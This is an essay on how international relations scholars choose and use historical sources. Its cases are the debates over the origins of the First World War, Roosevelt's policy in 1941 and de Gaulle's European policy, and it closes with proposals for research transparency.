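On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, calling up its reservists and moving its armies into position. Germany mobilised on 1 August and within days had attacked Luxembourg, Belgium and France. Britain entered the war on 4 August.

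From the 1930s to the 1950s, most historians thought the powers had slid into war without any of them really wanting it. According to a 2021 summary of Lieber's article, this view was politically attractive after 1945 because it made Hitler look like an exception in German history, which made it easier to bring West Germany into NATO. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor, reconstructed the July crisis almost hour by hour in a three-volume study that appeared in English in the 1950s. He found a great deal of German miscalculation, but he also blamed others, including the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, whom he faulted for not warning Germany in time.

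The Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer broke with this picture in two books of 1961 and 1969. He argued that German leaders had deliberately sought war to dominate Europe and protect their own position at home. His view was dominant by the 1970s, though Lieber thinks he lacked evidence for many of his claims about domination.

Historians' accounts have diverged since about 2000. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, used newly available papers to argue that German decision-makers consciously risked war because their country's position was getting worse. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) gave Serbia a much larger role in the war's origins. Verso's *Prudence vs Recklessness* contrasts the more common account of a German bid for power with a minority view that the international system and its shared restraints had broken down.

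Theorists who rely on Albertini's account have to explain how governments lost control of a crisis, while those who rely on Fischer's have to explain why Germany wanted a war.

### The cult of the offensive

In the summer of 1984, *International Security* marked seventy years since the assassination in Sarajevo with a set of articles on "The Great War and the Nuclear Age", two of which became standard works.

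Van Evera (1984) argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Europe's soldiers and politicians wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence, but officers explained this away. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch did not account for the protection that trenches gave the defenders.

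When governments believe that attack is easy, they expect conquest to take little effort, and they also think it necessary because their neighbours could conquer them. Mobilising a few days late might lose them the war, so they hurry and hide what they are doing. They are also tempted to fight a rival that is growing stronger while they can still win, a period Van Evera calls a window. A war started for that reason is preventive. In a pre-emptive war, a state moves first to gain the advantage of doing so or to keep the enemy from gaining it.

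Van Evera found both motives in 1914. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The German plan required the army to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège by surprise, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait. But Van Evera estimated that a government could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first, and he called the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure". He was more confident that German leaders saw a closing window of opportunity. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had said in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", and German leaders expected Russia's army to outgrow theirs by about 1917.

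In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, Snyder (1984) asked why armies preferred to attack when technology favoured defence, and traced the preference to their interests as organisations. An offensive lets officers plan in advance, keeps diplomats from interfering and promises prestige. In Germany no civilian effectively supervised the general staff. French officers used offensive doctrine to argue for longer military service, because everyone agreed that short-service conscripts were fit only for defence. In Russia one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another Austria-Hungary, and since no civilian could decide between them, Russia attacked both with too few troops.

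Snyder disagreed with Van Evera about the race to mobilise. He noted that armies assembled well back from the frontier so that an early attack could not overwhelm them, and that none expected a two-day lead to win the war. He conceded that Russia worried about a sudden German attack on France.

### Whose history they used

Van Evera cites Albertini in more than forty footnotes and Fischer's *War of Illusions* in just over twenty. He takes many of his quotations about German ambitions and the fear of Russia from Fischer. Most of his account of the July crisis comes from Albertini and the American historian Bernadotte Schmitt, including the claim that the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, thought his country could mobilise without Germany noticing at once.

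Van Evera was not, in Lustick's phrase, true to one school, and he argued that he didn't need to be. He held that the cult of the offensive fed German expansionism if Fischer was right, and explained the hasty mobilisations and the blunders if Germany was less aggressive than Fischer thought. This is a fair answer to any charge that he picked the convenient historian, but it also means that neither outcome of the Fischer controversy could have counted against his theory.

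Van Evera was most vulnerable on a point both camps accepted, that Germany had gone to war with a version of the Schlieffen Plan, named after Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen. Under this plan, most of the German army would sweep through Belgium, encircle the French near Paris within weeks and then turn on Russia. Scholars had thought the original papers were lost in the bombing of Potsdam in 1945, until the historian Gerhard Ritter found them in 1953. Ritter considered the plan reckless, and Van Evera relied on Ritter's edition of the papers. Snyder, too, treated the plan as the best German example of his argument.

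Some of Van Evera's evidence for German opinion comes from worse sources. Six of his footnotes cite *Conquest and Kultur*, a collection of bellicose German remarks that the US government printed in 1917, when it was at war with Germany. Two more cite similar wartime collections published in London, *501 Gems of German Thought* and *Germany's War Mania*. The editors chose these remarks because they were alarming, so the collections are not evidence of how many Germans thought that way. Van Evera concedes that such statements came mainly from the hawkish end of German politics, but says they reflected widely held assumptions. His better evidence for this is the private letters and conversations of ministers.

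Van Evera also relies on memoirs as evidence of the fear of secret mobilisation. Sazonov published his in the 1920s, when critics were blaming Russia for mobilising first, so he had a strong reason to say he had feared a German head start. Van Evera cites only in a footnote a remark by the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, who seemed to think Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia. Van Evera adds that Falkenhayn favoured moving first on other occasions, but the remark deserved a place in the main text.

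### Lieber's challenge

Lieber accepted Fischer's conclusion that Germany wanted the war but offered a different account of its military thinking. He argued that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", intending to dominate the continent and expecting a long and bloody struggle. In his account, they had no blueprint for quick victory, and their reason for attacking was not fear that another power would move first.

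He took the point about the blueprint from Terence Zuber, an American army officer turned historian who had worked through military papers that became available after German reunification. In a 1999 article and in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, Zuber argued that Schlieffen's famous memorandum was never a war plan. It used divisions that did not exist even in 1914. Schlieffen never tested it in a war game, and after his death it passed to his daughters with his private papers, reaching the army archive only in 1931. Zuber concluded that Schlieffen had written it to persuade the government to pay for a larger army, and that after the war German officers presented it as a perfect plan spoiled by men who were by then dead.

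That legend later found an audience abroad. *War Without Policy*, a study of the German army from 1866 to 1914, describes how American officers in the Cold War looked to German methods for a way to win in Europe against the odds, and how their interest gave rise to an admiring history of the general staff.

Lieber's account of German expectations of a long war drew on Stig Förster's *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges* (1995). Förster presents evidence that senior officers understood what modern weapons would do and expected a war of attrition if the first campaigns failed. The German decision to leave the Netherlands neutral supports him particularly well, because it was made partly so that goods could still reach Germany from overseas. An army that was sure of winning in six weeks would have had little reason to plan for this.

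Lieber argued that German planners had been nearly certain since 1911 or 1912 that Britain would fight. In his account, Germany asked for British neutrality during the July crisis without expecting to get it, and its generals welcomed the French and Russian mobilisations because these made Germany look like the victim.

### Lieber's own choice of historians

Lieber called his sources "the new historiography", which implies a consensus that did not exist on the Schlieffen Plan. Zuber's list of the debate includes at least nine articles in the journal *War in History* between 2001 and 2007, in which he and his critics Terence Holmes and Robert Foley answered one another. Lieber reported that critics thought Zuber had gone too far, but he still made the absence of a blueprint one of his main findings. That finding has since lost support. A volume edited by Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross contains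 a chapter by Foley called "The Schlieffen Plan—A War Plan" and one by Gerhard Gross, based on new sources, whose title begins "There Was a Schlieffen Plan".

Lieber's borrowings also fit together poorly. According to Zuber, the Germans meant to absorb a French attack near the frontier and then counter-attack. That strategy is much more cautious than one would expect from the Germany Fischer described, which was bent on dominating Europe. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a government may want a war and still prefer the enemy to attack first, but Zuber and Fischer did not share a view of German policy. Lieber took from Zuber the claim that there was no Schlieffen Plan, and from Fischer the claim that Germany's aims were aggressive. Keeping to one school, as Lustick suggested, would have ruled out this combination.

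His evidence on the long war is stronger, but it does not cover every German leader. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes a divided leadership. Schlieffen was convinced that Germany could beat France in a few weeks, while Moltke had doubts and came to expect a long war even as he carried the plan forward. Van Evera had quoted the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, who reported during the July crisis that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. The envoy's report is better evidence than the Kaiser's promise to departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, because rulers commonly make such promises to soldiers. But beating France in four weeks would not have ended the war with Russia or Britain, so an officer could have expected both a quick victory in the west and a long war.

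Snyder replied to Lieber in the same journal, in an exchange published as Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. Much of a defence was already in his 1984 article. He wrote that Schlieffen and Moltke both saw severe weaknesses in the plan, that Schlieffen's own war games had exposed some of them, and that the worries disappeared from later drafts without anyone having solved the problems. He had never claimed that the planners were ignorant. In a 1912 war game, the staff tested an offensive against Russia by adding Belgian and Dutch troops to the French attackers in the west and cutting the German defenders to an unrealistic number. The result was that Germany could not safely stand on the defensive there. The staff probably rigged the game because they suspected that a fair one would show otherwise. Förster's pessimistic generals, who expected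 a terrible war and urged it anyway, fit this account well.

Other critics dispute Snyder's reading of the plan itself. Snyder called the plan self-fulfilling on the grounds that it assumed France would join any war with Russia and then ensured this by attacking France. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* objects that Schlieffen had several plans and that Moltke, in 1911, wrongly treated this one as suitable for a war on two fronts. But Moltke was in command in 1914, so if he misread Schlieffen, Snyder is wrong about who made the mistake but still right about its consequence.

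### Exchanging the histories

Asking what would remain of each theory if the other side's historians were right is a fairer test than asking which historians are right. The table compares the claims of the two 1984 articles with Lieber's account of German thinking, on the assumption that his account is correct.

| Claim about Germany | Van Evera | Snyder | Lieber's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers believed attack had the advantage | The root of the other dangers | A bias that planners kept up despite warnings | They understood how strong defence was |
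| A fixed plan promised quick victory over France | Helps explain how the war spread | His main German example | There was no such plan |
| Germany attacked to avoid being second | True in modest measure | Doubtful | False |
| Leaders thought 1914 better than a later year | A key to German conduct | Typical of how officers think | True |

Van Evera's argument is weakened most in the first two rows. If Zuber is right, Snyder loses an example, but Snyder's account of the armies' interests could still apply to whatever plan they had. The claim in the last row survives in every case, which raises the question of whether the argument about windows holds without the belief in easy conquest.

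Suppose German leaders value victory at *V*, defeat at nothing and continued peace at *S*, and that fighting costs *c*. They think their chance of winning is *p* now and a lower *p′* in three years. If they wait, they expect a war to come anyway with probability *q*. The gain from fighting now instead of waiting is

(*p* − *q p′*)*V* − (1 − *q*)(*c* + *S*)

The invented values *V* = 100, *S* = 60, *p* = 0.5 and *p′* = 0.3 illustrate the formula. If leaders are certain that war will come (*q* = 1), the last part of the formula is zero and fighting now is better by 20. This is true for both a short war costing 20 and a long one costing 40, because leaders expect the same cost whether they fight now or later. If they think the chance of a later war is only a quarter, waiting is better by 17.5 with the short war and by 32.5 with the long one.

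A belief that war was inevitable could lead Germans to go to war in 1914 even if they expected it to be dreadful. Lieber himself reports that the civilian government believed war was inevitable and thought Germany's prospects were best in 1914. His claim that the generals expected a dreadful war is compatible with a preventive war, as are Mombauer's findings.

The result would support Van Evera's theory less, however. He argued that changes in the size of armies could frighten statesmen so much only if they thought attack was easy. But numbers and industry also matter in a war of attrition, so a German who expected one had good reason to dread Russia's plan to enlarge its army by 40% in four years. Van Evera can answer that German trenches would have held against the larger army too, as trenches on both sides did for years. Whether they would have held depends on how much larger the enemy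 became, and we can't settle that from the case of 1914 alone.

The older histories also pose a problem for Lieber's theory. He thinks the new evidence favours offensive realism, whose supporters hold that great powers try to dominate because dominance is the safest position. On Albertini's account, German leaders misjudged a good deal, including what Britain would do. Van Evera quotes the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, saying on 26 July that "we are sure of England's neutrality". Lieber's contrary evidence comes largely from military planning, and diplomats and soldiers may have expected different things. Such a mistake would be compatible with offensive realism, since a state can make a bid for dominance and misjudge its chances, but it would undermine Lieber's claim that German leaders went to war with their eyes open.

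Neither side relies much on Fischer's own explanation, that the German elite wanted expansion partly to save itself from reform at home. Both kinds of realist instead explain war by pressures between states. Lieber used Fischer's account of German aggression but attributed the aggression to the search for security. Van Evera did discuss the domestic motive, but he ingeniously turned this rival explanation into support for his own by arguing that the elite could win over the public only because ordinary Germans found arguments about security convincing.

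In *The Craft of International History* (2006), Marc Trachtenberg had urged political scientists to work with documents themselves. After Lieber wrote, he went back to the documents that Fischer cited, in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues. He judged many of Fischer's readings overdrawn or misleading. He agreed that Germany fought a preventive war but found similar thinking in Russia and France, and he thought Fischer had played down how far Germany was reacting to Russian moves. If he is right, a theory about one state's bid for dominance explains less of 1914, and Van Evera's theory about a continent-wide fear explains more.

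Two scholars in the forum disagreed with him. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, replied that only Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, and that Russia and France prepared for a continental war because they correctly expected one. Stephen Schuker, a historian, defended Fischer's readings and added that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. In his introduction, Jervis wrote that German fears did not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations. Jervis and Schuker disagreed about what counts as a reasonable fear, and more archival evidence is unlikely to change either man's mind.

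Snyder also returned to the case in *Better Now Than Later* (2014), whose subtitle calls 1914 "Everyone's Favored Year for War". Jack Levy debated the claim with him in print the next year. The idea is closer to Trachtenberg's account of Europe than to Fischer's. Scholars seem to read each new round of historical research as evidence against other people's theories. For example, Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, concluded that recent historical research creates serious problems for balance-of-power theory, deterrence, power transition theory and rationalist models. He thinks it points instead to leaders' motives and their overconfidence in their own predictions, which had long been themes of his own work.

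### Reading with the ending in mind

The explanation bias that comes with hindsight affects what historians of every school take as evidence and how certain they sound about causes. Mukharji and Zeckhauser take an example from Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote that an American elite headed by Theodore Roosevelt had used the popularity of guns to mobilise support for war with Spain in 1898. Roosevelt was then assistant secretary of the navy. President William McKinley was hesitant, and many in his cabinet opposed the war. Hobsbawm knew that Roosevelt would become president and that the United States would acquire an empire, and he used both facts to explain a decision made before either happened.

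Political scientists do something similar when they decide in advance what they are looking for. In *Reading History Forward*, Møller describes how scholars, himself included, studied medieval parliaments. Because later parliaments limited the power of kings, these scholars defined early ones as bodies that did so, and asked what had made rulers accept limits. Historians of the period say that rulers first summoned these assemblies for their own purposes. Because of their definition, the scholars overlooked the question of why a king would call one, along with most of the evidence that could answer it. Møller recommends reading historians widely before settling on a hypothesis, and looking for explanations in their work as well as facts. He warns that historians also read history backwards, citing the debate over Germany's "special path" to modernity.

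Fischer's critics made that complaint about him. He put great weight on a programme of annexations and economic control that officials drew up for the German chancellor in September 1914. By then the war was five weeks old, and a government that is winning battles may want things it had not thought of in July. Politics made the temptation stronger because, as Jervis observes, the Nazi period is harder to treat as an isolated episode if Germany was responsible for both world wars. People concerned with the origins of the second war therefore had a reason to care what historians concluded about the first.

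Moltke's remark about "the sooner the better" raises the same difficulty. It is famous because war came twenty months later. Generals had also urged war in earlier crises that ended peacefully, but scholars seldom collect those statements. Van Evera did consider a hypothetical case in which Europeans understood the strength of the defence. He concluded, with a lot of confidence for a hypothetical, that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would "in all likelihood" have been minor and soon forgotten.

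Evidence is less open to this problem when people created it before they knew the outcome and at some sacrifice to themselves. Jagow's recollection that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 to provoke a war dates from after the defeat, when Moltke was dead and Jagow had a reputation to protect. By contrast, the planners who decided to spare the Netherlands gave up an easier route for their armies years before anyone had a defeat to explain.

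## Choosing documents: Roosevelt in 1941 and de Gaulle in the 1960s

Trachtenberg could judge Fischer's readings because he went back to the documents Fischer had cited. Political scientists increasingly consult documents themselves, partly to escape the dependence on historians that Lustick described. But an archive holds far more documents than any set of footnotes could cite, so scholars who work there have to decide which ones matter, a job historians used to do for them.

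In a 2002 guide for students of international relations, Cameron Thies warned of investigator bias, in which researchers' expectations affect what they look for and how they read it. He also warned of unwarranted selectivity, which means using part of the available material without a good reason for leaving out the rest. Both problems can arise with archival documents as easily as with published works.

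### Did Roosevelt want a war?

The United States was still formally neutral in the Second World War when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Germany declared war on it four days later. Before the attack, President Franklin Roosevelt's government had cut off Japan's oil, and American warships escorting convoys to Britain had exchanged fire with German submarines.

Trachtenberg and John Schuessler argue that Roosevelt believed the country had to enter the war, knew that most Americans opposed this, and covertly raised tensions with Germany and Japan until the public would agree. On this view, a war with Japan was a "back door" into the war in Europe. Dan Reiter replies that Roosevelt played down clashes in the Atlantic, hoped to deter Japan, and kept within limits set by a public that already favoured a firm policy. The dispute matters for theory because many liberal scholars think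 that voters restrain democratic leaders from going to war. If Roosevelt manoeuvred voters into the war and still kept his office, that would be hard to reconcile with their view.

### Following the footnotes

Trachtenberg uses the 1941 case to teach a method that he thinks can produce fairly solid conclusions on a major question in three or four months. The reader finds the narrow claims that a historian's broad argument depends on, then reads the sources cited in the footnotes to see whether those sources support the claims.

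One of his examples is *A World at Arms*, in which the historian Gerhard Weinberg described Roosevelt as hoping to stay out of the war. Weinberg's main evidence was that from April 1941 the Americans could read German naval signals and used them to avoid incidents, when they could easily have used them to provoke some. In a footnote, Weinberg cites a chapter by the German historian Jürgen Rohwer and admits that his own interpretation "differs somewhat" from Rohwer's.

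Trachtenberg read Rohwer's chapter and found that it differed a good deal from Weinberg's account. Rohwer thought that Roosevelt had been moving towards an undeclared war since early spring. He counted at least eighty occasions on which the Americans dropped depth charges on real or suspected submarines, and found that only luck had prevented attacks on major German warships. The navies did steer convoys away from submarines, as Weinberg wrote, but the British played the key role in choosing the routes. Although the British badly wanted the United States in the war, they chose safe routes so that the convoys would arrive. The routing is therefore not evidence that Roosevelt wanted peace.

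The method also works on Jonathan Utley's account of the oil embargo. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, but said Japan could still buy some oil under licence. Utley argued that Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, quietly held back the money for these purchases, and that his superiors found out only in September, when it was too late to change course. If Utley is right, Roosevelt did not choose the policy that led to Pearl Harbor.

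Trachtenberg found a reply to Utley in a long endnote in a book by another historian, Waldo Heinrichs. Heinrichs cited documents in which Acheson was told to grant no licences until Roosevelt had met Winston Churchill in August. Trachtenberg then looked at the British records of that meeting, in which Roosevelt told Churchill that he had "every intention of maintaining economic measures in full force". The under secretary of state, Sumner Welles, described the oil restrictions to a British official in detail.

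This is strong evidence against Utley. Trachtenberg then concludes that Roosevelt deliberately chose a policy that he knew would probably lead to war with Japan. Roosevelt had warned several times that an embargo would push Japan into attacking the Dutch East Indies, the nearest large source of oil. But a president can knowingly risk war without wanting it, and the back-door argument holds only if Roosevelt wanted it.

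The method also fails when a source has no footnotes of its own. Reiter, Schuessler and Trachtenberg all used Rohwer's chapter or relied on someone who had. As Darnton (2018) points out in *Archives and Inference*, the chapter quotes many American documents without giving notes or locations, and none of the three political scientists identifies the originals.

### What nobody cited

Christopher Darnton, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared the American primary sources the three scholars had cited. He then asked where the best evidence on each disputed point was likely to be and whether any of the three had looked there. He found that they had few primary sources in common, among them a two-volume State Department collection on relations with Japan and one box of papers at the Roosevelt Library.

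The State Department published its collection in 1943, during the war and while Roosevelt was still president. According to the preface, the editors left out documents on American dealings with third countries over Japan. This omission is a serious problem for anyone testing the back-door argument, which links Roosevelt's policy towards Japan to his policy towards Britain and Germany. Later volumes fill some of the gap, but the three scholars hardly used them. None of their work on 1941 cites a Far Eastern volume with 922 pages of documents, or the volumes on Europe and the British Commonwealth.

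The three political scientists cite documents from 4 of the 174 boxes in the President's Secretary's File, a series at the Roosevelt Library that is entirely online. The historian Robert Dallek, whom all three cite enthusiastically, used about 24. In his one chapter on most of 1941, Dallek cites more primary sources than the three political scientists combined. His sources include unpublished opinion polls commissioned by the government and Roosevelt's reactions to them. None of the political scientists cites these papers, even though they disagree about how much public opinion constrained Roosevelt.

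The evidence from the August meeting with Churchill, held on warships off Newfoundland, has a similar problem. Roosevelt supposedly said there that he would "wage war, but not declare it" and would look for an incident. Darnton counts at least thirty people present, but the four Americans whose diaries the three scholars cite were not among them. Their only evidence for Roosevelt's words is what Churchill reported when he got home. Churchill may have reported them accurately, but he had good reason to give his colleagues an encouraging account.

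Darnton's examples show that surviving papers go through several rounds of selection before they reach a footnote. Governments decide what to release and what to print. Libraries put some series online and leave others in boxes. Scholars then search by keyword, which favours documents on whatever subject they typed in, whether crises or peace overtures, or they open a box because somebody else has already cited it. Finally, they choose what to quote.

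Reading everything would remove the later filters, and historians aim for something like it. Trachtenberg recalls being taught to look at all the sources. But the two largest series of Roosevelt's presidential papers, which the library had not digitised when Darnton wrote, contain about 3.5 million pages. Someone reading a page a minute for eight hours every day would need about twenty years to finish them.

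Political scientists have to take a sample of the documents, and readers usually can't tell how they chose it. Suppose that 240 documents in an archive bear on Roosevelt's intentions, and that 60 of them favour the deception argument and 180 count against it. (These numbers are invented.) A scholar on either side can easily find 20 supporting documents and quote every one of them correctly. Readers will see 20 quotations against 20 and conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced, when it is three to one against the deception argument. A random sample of 40 would have contained about 10 documents for the argument and 30 against it.

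Larger archives make selection bias worse, just as a larger body of historians' work does. Lee, in *Replication Data for The Library of Babel*, likewise argues that the size and opaque structure of archives tend to lead authors to confirm what they expected. This is a reason to doubt that more documents will settle such disputes. Schuessler and Reiter both expect future releases to help settle their disagreement about whether the American government deceived the public before the Iraq War of 2003. Darnton is doubtful, because scholars still disagree about 1941 even though an enormous quantity of high-level material is already available.

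### One folder, read to the end

Darnton then tested his own advice on the box that all three scholars had used. Its folder for 1941 contains 196 pages of correspondence involving Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior. In a letter of 23 June, the day after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Ickes urged Roosevelt to stop selling oil to Japan, suggesting that this might make it "not only possible but easy" to get into the war. Schuessler calls the letter the key piece of back-door evidence linked to Ickes.

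Ickes's letter is less impressive when read with the rest of the folder. In the same letter, he predicted that Japan would not attack the Dutch East Indies because it was too preoccupied with Russia, so he was hardly proposing to provoke an attack. Roosevelt asked whether he would still want an embargo if it caused Japan to attack Russia or the Indies, and soon told him that oil exports were outside his authority. Ickes offered to resign as petroleum coordinator. Roosevelt soothed him in a letter on 1 July, writing that it was "terribly important" for control of the Atlantic "to help to keep peace in the Pacific". Elsewhere in the folder, Ickes accused other departments of plotting against him and complained about the navy's plan to park 5,000 cars on a polo field.

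Darnton concludes that the folder "breaks rather sharply against the deception thesis", though he accepts that it doesn't disprove it. Even that seems too strong. If Ickes was outside the circle that made foreign policy, as Darnton persuasively argues, Roosevelt would not have confided a secret plan to him, so we learn little from finding no such plan in his letters. Roosevelt's own letter is better evidence, but he wrote it more than three weeks before he froze Japan's assets, and Trachtenberg's argument is mainly about what he did afterwards. Roosevelt's question to Ickes also supports Trachtenberg's argument, because it shows that the president knew an embargo might lead Japan to attack. Schuessler can no longer rely on one of his best quotations now that the whole folder has been read, but the folder doesn't settle what Roosevelt wanted.

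Darnton mostly advises other scholars to report how they searched. They should name the boxes and folders they examined, including the useless ones, and explain why they looked there. They should say whether they read a document in the archive, in a printed collection or online. When a letter looks like a major discovery, they should read what the same people wrote just before and after it. They also shouldn't use one document to establish a policy, its motive and the influence of public opinion all at once.

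### De Gaulle's farmers

Darnton did not claim that anyone had misquoted Roosevelt, but critics in a dispute about French policy in the 1960s made the more basic charge that many of the references were wrong.

Charles de Gaulle, the president of France from 1959 to 1969, kept his country in the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union. He pressed for its Common Agricultural Policy, which gave French farmers subsidies and a protected market, and he twice vetoed British membership. In the "empty chair" crisis of 1965–66, France boycotted many of the Community's meetings. Most historians attributed all this to his desire for national independence and grandeur. Andrew Moravcsik argued in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) that de Gaulle acted mainly for commercial interests, above all those of farmers, and that his grand talk was partly a "deliberate deception".

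Moravcsik wrote that scholars studying what governments wanted should prefer "hard" primary sources to "soft" ones. One reviewer observed that his example of using hard sources was the hundred or more interviews he had conducted, which did not seem so different from what many of his colleagues did.

Lieshout, Segers and van der Vleuten (2004), in *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and The Choice for Europe*, checked the references behind Moravcsik's chapters on de Gaulle. They judged 127 of the 221 references (57%) inaccurate, according to an appendix to *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?* (2019), which is itself very critical of Moravcsik. Many references led to passages on a different subject, such as another set of negotiations. Others took statements out of context or misreported them. Lieshout had called Moravcsik's book convincing in print only a year before the 2004 paper, so he probably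 did not begin as a hostile reader.

The 57% counts a harmless slip and a reversed meaning equally, as one inaccurate reference each, so it does not measure how wrong the book's argument is. The direction of the errors is more informative. Careless mistakes should not favour one side, but Lieshout and colleagues found a pattern of bias towards the economic thesis in all four episodes they examined. They also found that the claim of deliberate deception rested on a single memorandum by Alain Peyrefitte, which Moravcsik had quoted from a secondary work. They thought Moravcsik exaggerated in calling Peyrefitte de Gaulle's "closest associate".

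Correct quotation would not have ended the argument, because the same accurately quoted passage can support different readings. The 2019 appendix quotes de Gaulle's memoirs at length, including a passage in which he says that France was prepared to leave the Community if its demands on agriculture were not met. *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?* treats this as evidence that geopolitics mattered more to him than trade, since leaving would have cost France the agricultural policy. But threatening to leave is also an ordinary way to get a better deal for one's farmers.

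### Moravcsik's answer

According to the 2019 appendix, Moravcsik had not replied to the source check fifteen years after it appeared. He had answered earlier critics in *Beyond Grain and Grandeur* (2000), where he admitted several mistakes, including giving the wrong date and occasion for a remark by de Gaulle about agriculture. He also accepted that two quotations from another scholar's archival research mildly supported a geopolitical interpretation.

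Moravcsik (2012), in *Charles de Gaulle and Europe*, restated the economic account and wrote that no critic had produced a significant amount of evidence against it. He conceded, on the question of deception, that de Gaulle had sincere geopolitical aims as well as tactical ones. But he accused his opponents of selective citation. At a press conference in January 1963, de Gaulle answered one question about British membership and another about a proposed nuclear force. The historian Garret Martin had used the answer about nuclear weapons to explain de Gaulle's European policy in general. Moravcsik pointed out that the 1,877-word answer about Britain was almost entirely about trade and farming.

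Moravcsik was right to object to Martin's choice of answer, but the length of the other answer is weak evidence of motive, because a president turning down an applicant to a trading bloc will talk about trade whatever his reasons. His claim that economics also dominated de Gaulle's private conversations is stronger, although he does not say how many conversations he examined or how he counted them. His best evidence is France's conduct during the empty chair crisis, when it left a deputy in Brussels and went ahead with planned tariff cuts. A government that mainly wanted to break the Community's power over its members would probably have done more damage. This evidence does not depend on the disputed quotations, so the economic account could be largely right even though many of the book's references were wrong.

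The two sides disagree about what most historians think. Milward (2000), in *A Comment on the Article by Andrew Moravcsik*, mentioned an "almost unanimous rejection" of Moravcsik's view by scholars of de Gaulle's foreign policy, though he himself agreed with Moravcsik about the empty chair crisis. Twelve years later, Moravcsik wrote that most scholars of de Gaulle's policy towards European integration accepted the economic view. Some historians had changed their minds by then, but the two men were also counting different people. Specialists on the European Community read a lot about grain prices, while specialists on foreign policy read more about NATO and nuclear weapons.

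Trachtenberg also took part in this dispute. In *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and Europe* (2000), he accepted that the passages Moravcsik cited suggested that agriculture was fundamental, and he went back to the sources to check. He also admitted he had assumed Moravcsik was wrong "without looking at a single document". Moravcsik reports that Trachtenberg later moved closer to the economic view.

Trachtenberg's candour reveals a weakness in checking footnotes. His book on method advises readers to use their general sense of how states behave to spot the claims that need checking. This saves time, but whose footnotes scholars check then depends on their expectations. A realist who checks only claims that surprise realists will find mistakes mainly in non-realists' work, even if realists make just as many.

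### Rules for showing the evidence

From 2010 Moravcsik campaigned for rules that would make such checks easier. Under his proposal, active citation, an author links each contestable claim to an excerpt from the source and a note explaining how the excerpt supports the claim. In 2013 he wrote that another book on European integration, Sebastian Rosato's *Europe United*, contained selective citation and "outright misreadings of sources". Lieshout and colleagues had found much the same faults in Moravcsik's own book.

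Other political scientists proposed broader rules. Under an initiative called Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT), journal editors agreed to require authors to share their evidence, or explain why they could not, and to describe how they had collected and analysed it. The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University developed Annotation for Transparent Inquiry, which shows an author's notes and source excerpts beside the online article.

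These rules would have been very useful to readers of *The Choice for Europe*. If 127 of its 221 references were faulty, a reviewer who picked five at random had a chance of finding at least one faulty reference equal to

1 − (94/221 × 93/220 × 92/219 × 91/218 × 90/217) = 99%

A reviewer who had the excerpts could have checked five references in about an hour. Without such checks, six years passed before anyone published a systematic one. Five checks would be much less reliable for a better book. If only 5% of its references were faulty, they would find at least one faulty reference about 23% of the time.

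Some objections to the rules are practical. Preparing excerpts takes a lot of time, archives and publishers may not allow copying, and people who gave interviews in confidence could be harmed. Jeffrey Isaac, who edited the journal *Perspectives on Politics*, refused to sign the editors' statement and argued that the discipline should worry more about the public importance of its questions than about uniform procedures. Jack Snyder objected that a single document seldom settles a scholarly debate. He argued that a persuasive study needs a clear theory and a narrative that explains how its many different pieces of evidence fit together, and that a reader can't judge this from a list of excerpts.

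Confidentiality is a strong reason for exceptions in research on living people, but it hardly applies to Roosevelt's letters, which the library has already put online. Snyder's objection is harder to answer. The letter from Ickes is quoted accurately, but a reader needs the rest of the folder to see why it is weak evidence. A longer excerpt would help a little.

Readers learn nothing from this about documents that an author never cited. The table compares what a reader could detect from the excerpts, from complete copies of the cited documents, and from the list of boxes that Darnton recommends.

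| Problem | Linked excerpts | Complete cited documents | List of boxes searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation, or a reference to the wrong subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quotation taken out of context | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Contrary letter left out, from a box the author opened | No | No | If the reader opens the box |
| Relevant box that the author never opened | No | No | Yes |
| Paper that officials destroyed or never wrote | No | No | No |

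Even an open and diligent author can choose documents badly. Charles Beard's *President Roosevelt and the Coming of the War, 1941* (1948) was an early version of the deception argument. Beard used the exhibits from the congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor, the best collection available at the time, and compared different versions of the same document. When he couldn't find a press release he had read about, he asked the State Department for it and told his readers that officials had denied it existed.

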